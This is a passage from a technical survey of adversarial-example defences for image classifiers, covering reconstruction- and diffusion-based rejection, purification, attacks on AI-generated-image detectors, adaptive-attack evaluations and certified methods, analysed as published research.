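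The theory behind the method is much weaker than the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perturbation shifts the average gradient if the data form a Gaussian with equal spread in all directions. But in such data, the gradient's length would barely reveal a small perturbation. Suppose each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values has a standard deviation of 0.25. A clean image's squared distance from the average, measured in standard deviations, is then about 3,072, give or take 78. Changing every value by 4/255 typically adds only about 12. The proof also predicts a clearer difference at lower noise levels, but the detectors did worst at those levels. The method probably works because real images vary very little in some directions, which the Gaussian model ignores.

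Another result suggests that the detector responds more to fine texture than to unfamiliar content. With a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, it detected attacks on CIFAR-10 images with areas under the curve from 0.966 to 0.999 at a limit of 2/255. This helps a defender who has no diffusion model for the right dataset. But a detector that works this well across datasets may miss clean photographs from unknown classes, which Spigler's score was also meant to reject.

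The method needs much more computation than computing a single residual does. On one graphics card, it took 0.04 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 2.4 seconds per ImageNet photograph.

### How strong were the attacks?

In all 12 tests, the attacker ignored the detector. Zhang and colleagues describe two of the attacks, AutoAttack and the Minimum-Margin Attack, as adaptive, but both target only the classifier, so they are oblivious in the terms used here.

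Zhang and colleagues also ran one white-box test on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 4/255. The attacker maximised

classifier's loss − α · squared discrepancy

where α sets the weight of the detector. At α = 0, the attack fooled the classifier 96% of the time and the area under the curve was 1.0000. At α = 1, the attack succeeded only 4% of the time and the area was 0.9154. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is robust, because an image that resembles clean data is harder to misclassify.

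The test doesn't justify that conclusion. It uses the fixed weighted sum whose weaknesses we saw earlier. The useful weights may lie between the two extremes, but Zhang and colleagues give the success rate only at α = 0 and α = 1. At α = 0.00001, the area had already fallen to 0.9353. If the detector's outputs for clean and attacked images followed normal distributions with the same spread, about 31% of the attacked images would pass a threshold that rejects 5% of clean ones. We don't know how many of those images also fooled the classifier, so we can't calculate the undetected rate.

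A stronger test would attack the same detector with the selective or orthogonal steps of Bryniarski and colleagues. The attacker would also have to average the detector's gradient over several random draws of noise, since a step that works for one draw may fail for another.

### Cleaning is different from rejecting

Defences more often use diffusion models to clean images than to reject them. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that adds a small amount of noise to the input, runs the diffusion model's denoising steps, and classifies the result. The noise is meant to drown out the perturbation, and the denoising should restore the image.

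A cleaning system always gives an answer, and its main drawback is that it changes some genuine images enough to mislabel them. A rejecting system leaves the image unchanged, but it may reject genuine images, which is its main drawback. High accuracy after cleaning is therefore weak evidence that a rejection threshold would work well, because cleaning might restore the correct label to an adversarial image whose residual was too short to trigger a rejection.

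Yoon and colleagues combined the two by using the gradient's length to decide how much to clean. Their system added noise of σ = 0.25 if the length was above 25, and σ = 0.05 otherwise. The attack in the table below accounted for the cleaning and averaged over its random noise, but it wasn't designed to shorten the gradient.

| Noise added before cleaning | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
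|---|---|---|
| Always 0.25 | 86.14% | 70.01% |
| Always 0.05 | 93.35% | 6.08% |
| Chosen by gradient length | 95.74% | 69.85% |

Choosing the noise level recovered almost all of the undefended classifier's 95.80% clean accuracy. (The system did better on clean images than one that always adds noise at level 0.05, which should not happen, so the tests may have used different settings.) But if an attacker kept the gradient short, the system would add only the weaker noise, which gave almost no protection (second row).

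Yoon and colleagues' joint attack shortens the gradient, but they don't report how the combined system performs against it. The joint attack may also have been too weak to exploit the vulnerability. Against cleaning with no added noise, it left accuracy at 80.8%, compared with 76.9% for an attack that ignored the gradient's length. It always devotes half of each step to shortening the gradient, which is another fixed weighting.

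Sun and colleagues replace this choice between two levels with a continuous one. Existing methods use the same timestep t* for every image, which can be too much for some images and too little for others. In one of their examples, cleaning with t* = 100 made the classifier label a dog as a frog, while t* = 60 gave the correct label. In another, t* = 100 left too much of the perturbation in place. They set the timestep for each image by

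t(x) = f(‖∇log pₜ(x)‖, t*)

where the gradient comes from a fixed reference noise level and f increases the timestep for longer gradients. On a batch of CIFAR-10 images, the length grew steadily as they raised the attack's limit from 0 to 8/255. Sun and colleagues report that their method improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images, including under a white-box attack adapted to the defence. The method doesn't reject anything, so it can tolerate some overlap between clean and attacked images. A clean image with a long gradient gets more noise than it needs, but the classifier may still label it correctly. The risk from a deliberately shortened gradient remains, because the attacker can use it to reduce the cleaning.

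### Attacks on detectors of AI-generated images

Some detectors use reconstruction error to tell AI-generated images from real photographs. They label an image as generated if the error is low and real if it is high, on the assumption that a generative model reconstructs its own images more accurately than photographs. A classifier's guard uses the same kind of measurement to decide whether to reject an input as adversarial, so the same attack has different consequences.

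| Effect of the attack | Generated-image detector | Guard that rejects high error |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the error | A generated image passes as real | The guard refuses a genuine image |
| Lowers the error | A real photograph is labelled as generated | The guard may accept a bad input |

Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, attacked three such detectors in both directions. DIRE runs a diffusion model backwards to turn the image into noise, then forwards to reconstruct it, and gives the pixel differences between the two images to a trained classifier. LaRE² adds noise to the image's internal code and measures how well the diffusion model predicts that noise. AEROBLADE uses only the autoencoder found in many diffusion models and measures how visually similar the image is to its reconstruction.

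Jiang and colleagues tested each detector with four image generators, using 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images per generator. Their white-box attack, with 100 steps and a limit of 8/255, reduced accuracy to nearly 0% for all 12 combinations of detector and generator. The attack computed gradients through the whole reconstruction. Storing the intermediate images from DIRE's many steps would normally take too much memory, so the attack recomputed them instead.

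*Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), from the previous year, reported much better results for DIRE. On face images, DIRE kept between 39% and 99.7% accuracy under attack, depending on the dataset, while two ordinary classifiers fell to 0%. However, the attack, as described, takes the classifier's gradient at the image itself, before the reconstruction step. The two studies used different images, so the comparison isn't exact, but an attack that skips the reconstruction could easily make DIRE look stronger than it is.

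The attack on AEROBLADE is the most relevant result for a guard. Accuracy fell to near 0% on a balanced test set, so the attack reversed the labels of nearly all the real photographs as well as the generated images. AEROBLADE classifies an image as generated when its reconstruction error is below a threshold, so the attack must have lowered the error of the real photographs. A small perturbation can therefore substantially reduce an image's reconstruction error.

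Jiang and colleagues' attack doesn't show that an adversarial example would pass a guard, because their attacker only had to change the error, while an attacker facing a guard also has to change the classifier's label. But an attacker who starts from a genuine image only has to keep the error from rising too far. AEROBLADE's autoencoder is also not a denoiser at a known noise level, so its error is not a log-density gradient.

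Jiang and colleagues' attacks also transferred to detectors the attacker had no access to, but this is less of a threat to a guard. Accuracy fell to about 50%, mostly because the detectors put every image in the same class. On AEROBLADE, accuracy was exactly 50% in every combination. AEROBLADE labels pure noise as "real" because noise reconstructs badly, so the transferred perturbations probably raised the reconstruction error of every image. A guard would then refuse them all, which is the forced false rejection described earlier.

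Cleaning the images first did not protect the detectors. It removed the small differences they rely on, which lowered accuracy even on unattacked images, to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE. A guard that both cleans and rejects images should therefore measure the error on the original image.

In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked AEROBLADE and two newer detectors, HFI and RDD, which correct the reconstruction error for effects such as plain backgrounds. They changed only generated images, so they always tried to raise the error. One attack maximised the visual difference between the perturbed image and its reconstruction. The other moved the image's internal code as far as possible from its original value.

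With changes of 3/255 or 4/255, the area under the curve generally fell to 0.5 or below. The attack on the visual difference was stronger, but its changes were easier to see. JPEG compression and blurring did not restore reliable detection. The attacks transferred between the autoencoders of three image generators, so the attacker didn't need to know which one the detector used. The test used only 300 generated and 100 real images.

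This is further evidence that an attacker can make a guard reject good inputs, even without knowing the exact autoencoder. Because raising the error makes rejection more likely, it doesn't show that an attacker can get a bad input accepted.

Both studies also show a practical disadvantage of large generative models. Few defenders can train their own, so they are likely to use one that anyone can download, as Zhang and colleagues did for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attacker who guesses which model the guard uses can compute its gradients exactly, without training dozens of substitutes as Carlini and Wagner did for MagNet.

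## Can rejection withstand attackers who know about it?

Rejection rules have a poor record against attackers who know about them. In two large studies, researchers designed attacks for 23 published defences, many of them detectors, and got past every one. Strong claims about detection are also doubtful on theoretical grounds, because anyone with a detector that reliably caught perturbed images could use it to build an unusually robust classifier. Some defences still forced attackers to make larger changes, and a few methods come with a proof of limited protection.

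### Ten detectors and thirteen defences

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Three used a second neural network to recognise attacked images, and three used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Two used other statistical tests, and two blurred the image or added randomness to the classifier. Six of the ten did significantly worse than expected even when the attacker did not know about the detector. One detector had caught 99% of simple attacks, but it caught only 81% of stronger ones and rejected 28% of clean images. White-box attacks, in which the attacker knows how the detector works, defeated all ten.

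The detector that resisted attack best switches off random parts of the classifier and rejects an image if the predictions vary too much. It looked fairly secure against Carlini and Wagner's first white-box attack, catching 60% of the adversarial examples, but they traced the attack's failure to a badly scaled loss. Their second attack searched for images that many versions of the classifier with random parts switched off would all mislabel, and it succeeded 98% of the time.

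By 2020, most designers were testing their defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all of these defences had passed such a test, but the team found a better attack on each using existing techniques. The original attacks had failed because they used unsuitable loss functions, ran for too few steps or were needlessly complex.

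### The cases closest to reconstruction

A linear autoencoder keeps only an image's first few principal components, so its squared reconstruction error is the sum of the squares of the components it drops. One of the ten detectors used nearly the same measure, rejecting images with unusually large values in the last components.

On MNIST, this worked against an oblivious attack. Carlini and Wagner found that it worked because the images' borders are almost always black in genuine digits but slightly grey in ordinary adversarial examples. The last 74 components lie mostly on the border and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the training images' variance, so even a faint grey stands out. On CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images.

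An attacker can evade such a detector by changing only the first few components. If δ is a change of this kind, the linear autoencoder r(x) = VVᵀx returns it in full, so VVᵀδ = δ and

r(x + δ) − (x + δ) = r(x) − x

If an attacker changes only the components that a projection keeps, the residual is exactly the same as for the clean image. This restriction doesn't necessarily make the attack much harder. Carlini and Wagner trained a convolutional classifier on MNIST images that they had projected onto a limited number of components and back, so that only changes to those components could affect the label. With 25 or more components, the classifier was 99% accurate but no harder to fool than an ordinary one. A denoising autoencoder has a similar weakness to changes along the data surface.

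Another of the ten detectors estimated the density of the classifier's internal features and rejected images whose features lay in sparse regions. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial example had a higher estimated density than the original image 80% of the time, even though the attack was oblivious to the detector. This detector used features instead of pixels, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any score that assumes adversarial examples are improbable.

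One of the thirteen later defences, a classifier built from a variational autoencoder, used reconstruction error directly. For each class, it encoded the image as if it belonged to that class and computed a score from four terms: the reconstruction error, how badly the code predicted the class, and two measures of how probable the code was. It also rejected images with unusual class probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues found that only the class-prediction term varied much between classes, so the reconstruction error had little influence on the label. They reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 by attacking that term alone. The rejection rule, which they hadn't yet targeted, caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. A further attack on CIFAR-10 matched the image's features to those of an image from another class and got past the whole defence every time.

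The thirteen also included ME-Net, which deletes random pixels, reconstructs the image and classifies the result. Its designers' attack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 35%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 15% by averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step. A second version of ME-Net added adversarial training, in which the classifier is trained on attacked images. Its accuracy fell to 32% under attack, while adversarial training without ME-Net gave more than 40%. The reconstruction step made the classifier easier to attack, probably because the attack used in training was too weak.

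### Rules for a fair test

The two studies give similar advice on testing a defence:

- Attack the complete system with a loss that improves only when the attack gets closer to success.
- Run the attack until it stops improving, and repeat it from different starting points. For one defence, Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy from 48% to 10% just by taking larger steps and more of them. Repeats and a second kind of attack brought it to 0%.
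- If the defence is random, average the gradient over many random draws.
- Check whether the claim is plausible. One defence claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST after changes to 55 pixels, but changing 25 can be enough to alter how people read a digit.
- Report at least the detection rate at 1% false rejections, as Carlini and Wagner suggest.
- Test on more than MNIST, and publish the code.

No standard attack can replace designing an attack for each defence. AutoAttack, a widely used automatic collection of attacks, had been run on four of the thirteen defences. It only partly succeeded on two of them, which Tramèr and colleagues' own attacks broke completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to many detectors.

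### Turning a detector into a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a way to check a claim about detection without running an attack. Suppose a classifier with a reject option is robust on an image x at distance ε. This means it accepts x and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every other image within ε of x. Tramèr proves that we can use it to build a classifier that never rejects and is robust on x at distance ε/2.

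The new classifier handles an input z in two steps:

1. Run the original system on z. If it accepts z, return its label.
2. If it rejects z, search for any image within ε/2 of z that it accepts, and return the label of that image. If there is none, guess.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach z. If the original system accepts z, the label is correct, because z is within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search must find an image the system accepts, because x is within ε/2 of z and the system accepts x. The search may find a different image w, but w is at most ε/2 from z, and so at most ε from x. Since the system accepts w, its label for w must be correct. The same argument shows that a code that can detect a given number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

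This classifier would be too slow to use, because the search in the second step is usually intractable for a neural network, but it needs no more training data than the detector. Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than computation, seems to limit robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images but does much worse on attacked test images. If he is right, a detector that is robust on 90% of images at 8/255 should surprise us as much as a classifier that is robust on 90% at 4/255. The best classifier at the time was robust on about 79% at 4/255.

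Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. The table gives four examples.

| Detector | Perturbation limit | Claimed robust accuracy, with rejection | Best known classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder classifier, CIFAR-10 | 26/255 | At least 80% | 44% |
| From the paper that proposed the PCA detector, ImageNet | 10/255 | At least 76% | 30% |
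| Statistical test on internal features, CIFAR-10 | L2 size of 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| Noise test on the classifier's outputs, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |

The first two are the defences from the previous subsections that come closest to reconstruction. The last shows that a plausible claim can pass the check and still be false, because Tramèr and colleagues later fooled its classifier every time without being detected.

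We can apply the same check to the diffusion-based detector of Zhang and colleagues, which separated clean from attacked CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly at 4/255. Suppose it is paired with a classifier with 95% accuracy, rejects 1% of clean images and misses 1% of attacked ones. If these rates held for every possible attack, they would imply a classifier with at least 93% robust accuracy at 2/255, while the best in Tramèr's comparison had 85%. Zhang and colleagues' results came from oblivious attacks, so the rates would probably be worse against a good adaptive attack.

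The theorem doesn't prove that detection is impossible. A detector that passes every test might be a breakthrough, and nobody has proved that extra computation can't make classifiers more robust. The theorem also allows detection to work at twice the distance of classification, which could be useful. It covers only small changes to genuine images. Static and pictures from unknown classes have no correct label to recover, so the theorem doesn't apply to rejecting them with a reconstruction score.

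### Comparing predictions instead of pixels

An attacker tries to change the pixels as little as possible and the prediction as much as possible. For this reason, Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, argue that a detector should measure changes in the prediction. They train an autoencoder r to minimise

D(M(x) ‖ M(r(x)))

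where M(x) is the classifier's list of class probabilities for x, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists are identical and grows as they differ. The classifier's weights stay fixed. The reconstruction doesn't have to resemble the original and can look like noise, as long as the classifier treats both in the same way. The same divergence then serves as the detection score. If it is above a threshold, the system uses the label of the reconstruction instead of the label of the original.

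MagNet's probability detectors make a similar comparison, but with an autoencoder trained on pixel errors. Vacanti and Van Looveren compared the two kinds of training against attackers who didn't know about the defence. They gave a classifier only the reconstructions of attacked images. On CIFAR-10's colour photographs, the classifier's accuracy was 80% with their autoencoder and 17% with one trained on pixel errors. On MNIST, the difference was less than half a percentage point. Their detection score had an area under the curve of 0.999 on MNIST and 0.89 to 0.93 on CIFAR-10 for the two strongest attacks.

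The score may also cause fewer needless rejections. On CIFAR-10 images with ordinary corruption such as noise and blur, it averaged about three to six times as high when the corruption made the label wrong as when it left the label unchanged. A pixel-based score often can't separate these cases.

In a white-box test, the area under the curve stayed above 0.97 on MNIST and fell to 0.73–0.77 on CIFAR-10 for the same two attacks. These figures don't measure how well the detector handles evasion, because the attacks were designed only to make the classifier mislabel the reconstruction. On CIFAR-10, the classifier still labelled more than 90% of the attacked images correctly when it received them directly, so the attacks raised the score by making its predictions for the image and the reconstruction disagree.

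Under such an attack, flagging an image can cause an error, because the system replaces a label that is usually right with one that the attack has made wrong. If the system rejected flagged images instead, it would refuse images that the classifier could have labelled correctly.

To evade the detector, an attacker would need the classifier to give the image and its reconstruction the same wrong label with similar probabilities. The divergence could then be close to zero. The attacker can compute gradients for both predictions, so they could optimise the two together, as Carlini and Wagner did with MagNet's reformer. Vacanti and Van Looveren don't report this attack. They show that replacing the autoencoder with a version from earlier in its training raised accuracy on the reconstructions from nearly 0% to between 68% and 74%. But the attack in that test had targeted only one autoencoder,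 which was also the weakness of MagNet's first grey-box test.

### Training the autoencoder on attacks

Lo and colleagues tried two defenses against the attacks that had defeated their one-class autoencoders. The first was adversarial training with attacks that raised the error on the known class. The second, PrincipaLS, added a restriction on the code that leaves an attacker less to manipulate. At each position in the image, the code had to be a multiple of one learned vector, and the map of these multiples had to be a combination of eight learned maps. The table shows the area under the curve when the attacker changes both familiar and unfamiliar images.

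| Autoencoder | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.051 | 0.088 | 0.034 |
| Adversarial training | 0.357 | 0.368 | 0.145 |
| Adversarial training and restricted code | 0.706 | 0.613 | 0.246 |

The improvement was large and didn't reduce performance on clean images from these datasets. However, even the best version was worse than guessing on CIFAR-10. Lo and colleagues also tried two attacks designed for the restricted code, but neither did better than the standard one. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports somewhat higher areas for the same method under AutoAttack, at 0.773, 0.675 and 0.296, possibly because the settings differed, but only 0.089 on SVHN.

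This kind of training mainly addresses forced rejections, because it teaches the autoencoder to keep its error low on familiar images that have been attacked. Adversarial examples are also attacked familiar images, so the training could make evasion easier by keeping their error low, which makes a guard more likely to accept them. Lo and colleagues had no classifier to protect and didn't test this.

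Another approach is to train the model behind the detector on attacks that the detector misses. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) did this for a model that predicts electricity use 12 hours ahead. An autoencoder checks the incoming measurements and raises an alarm if the reconstruction error is too high, which happens four or five times a month on clean data. The attack changes the measurements step by step to make the forecast worse and stops just before triggering the alarm. Anand and Pappas then retrained the forecasting model on the attacked measurements with the correct answers. For comparison, they trained another model on attacks with a fixed size limit.

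| Limit on the attack | Attack size | Average error under attack | Error per unit of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder's threshold | 634 | 225 | 0.35 |
| Threshold on the forecast error | 236 | 108 | 0.46 |
| Fixed size | 397 | 154 | 0.39 |

All three models had an average error of about 46 on clean data. Anand and Pappas report that training against the autoencoder's threshold made the model about 10% more robust, but that figure refers to the last column. The autoencoder let through larger attacks, and the actual error was 46% higher than with the fixed limit. On three other datasets, retraining lowered the error under attack by 3% to 16%. The largest reduction came from better forecasts on clean data, while the attack added nearly twice as much error as before. The attack may also have been weak, since it stopped at the first step that would have raised an alarm instead of looking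 for a way around it.

In the second row, a threshold on the forecast error kept attacks much smaller, with only two or three false alarms a year. This limits the damage, because a smaller attack on a forecast usually does less harm. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, so limiting the attack's size helps only if the attack becomes too small to change the label.

### Methods with a guarantee

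A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack, including any developed later, can succeed on a given image with a perturbation below a certain size.

Tramèr shows how to turn a certified classifier into a detector: accept an image only if its label provably stays the same everywhere within ε/2. Suppose a genuine image passes this test, and an attacker moves it by up to ε to another image that also passes. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so both must have the same label. Rejection thus doubles the distance that the guarantee covers.

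The drawback is that the system rejects every clean image for which the proof fails. Tramèr cites a CIFAR-10 classifier with a guarantee for 39% of test images at 4/255. The detector built from it would have a guarantee for the same share at 8/255, but it would accept and correctly label only 39% of clean images.

A detector that Sheikholeslami and colleagues published in 2021 gives almost the same protection without this construction. Its guarantee covers 37% of images at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255, while certified classifiers reach 39% and 33% at half those distances. These results closely match the factor of two in Tramèr's theorems, though they are several years old and newer methods may guarantee more.

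Denoisers fit naturally into another certified method, randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, cleans every copy with the denoiser, and classifies the results. It returns the most common label. If the probability p of that label is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 size below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.99, R is 0.2 × 2.33, or about 0.47. If the system also rejected images with a smaller R, it could protect against changes of up to 0.93. That is still less than half of Carlini and Wagner's average of 2.05 for an undefended MNIST network.

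More noise gives a larger radius for the same p. To cover changes of 2.05 with rejection, the system would need an R of 1.03. At p = 0.999, this requires σ = 0.33, or noise with a typical L2 size of 9.3 on MNIST. The denoiser then has to recover the digit from much noisier copies. If it often fails, p falls, and the system either loses its guarantee or rejects the image.

Unlike the reconstruction score, this guarantee doesn't depend on the denoiser being close to ideal. It covers the denoiser and the classifier together, so an attacker gains nothing by targeting the denoiser separately. The denoiser also works on noisy images like those it trained on. Because the system estimates p from random samples, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and each input needs many passes through both networks. The method also doesn't identify unfamiliar inputs. A letter or a patch of static could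 get the same digit label on nearly every noisy copy, and the system would accept it.

### What imperfect rejection is worth

Even when an attacker can evade a detector, doing so may require larger changes to the input. The table shows the average L2 size of successful white-box attacks in Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors.

| Detector | Dataset | Without the detector | With the detector |
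|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring the image | MNIST | 2.05 | No increase |
| Extra class for attacked images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Random changes to the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Density of internal features | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Second network on internal features | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Random changes to the classifier | CIFAR-10 | About 0.2 | 1.1 |

MagNet's increases of 37% and 50% are in the middle of this range. On MNIST, people can begin to notice changes of 3.7 or 3.8, but on CIFAR-10 even the fivefold increase left the changes invisible. Forcing the attacker to make larger changes therefore matters mainly when someone looks at the images or something else limits how much the attacker can change. A large increase on MNIST also may not carry over to photographs. For example, the density detector had the largest effect on MNIST but didn't work on CIFAR-10, even against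 an oblivious attack.

Rejection can also stop some attacks altogether. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested trains a separate detector for each class on attacked images. The designers' own attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes, although an attacker needs to raise only one. Tramèr and colleagues' corrected attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 30% to 11% for one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% for another, with 5% false rejections and a perturbation limit of 8/255. More steps and restarts lowered these figures by only about one percentage point, so some of the protection is probably real. But ordinary adversarial training protected better than either version, without rejecting any inputs.

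A rejection can also alert the defender to an attack. Suppose each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through. An attacker who can keep trying has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 99.5% chance in fifty. If the defender blocks the attacker after the first rejection, the chance stays at 10%. But if the system wrongly rejects 3% of genuine users' images, the same policy would block 46% of those users by the time each had submitted 20 images. Blocking also helps little against a white-box attacker, who can test images on a private copy of the system and submit only one that passes.
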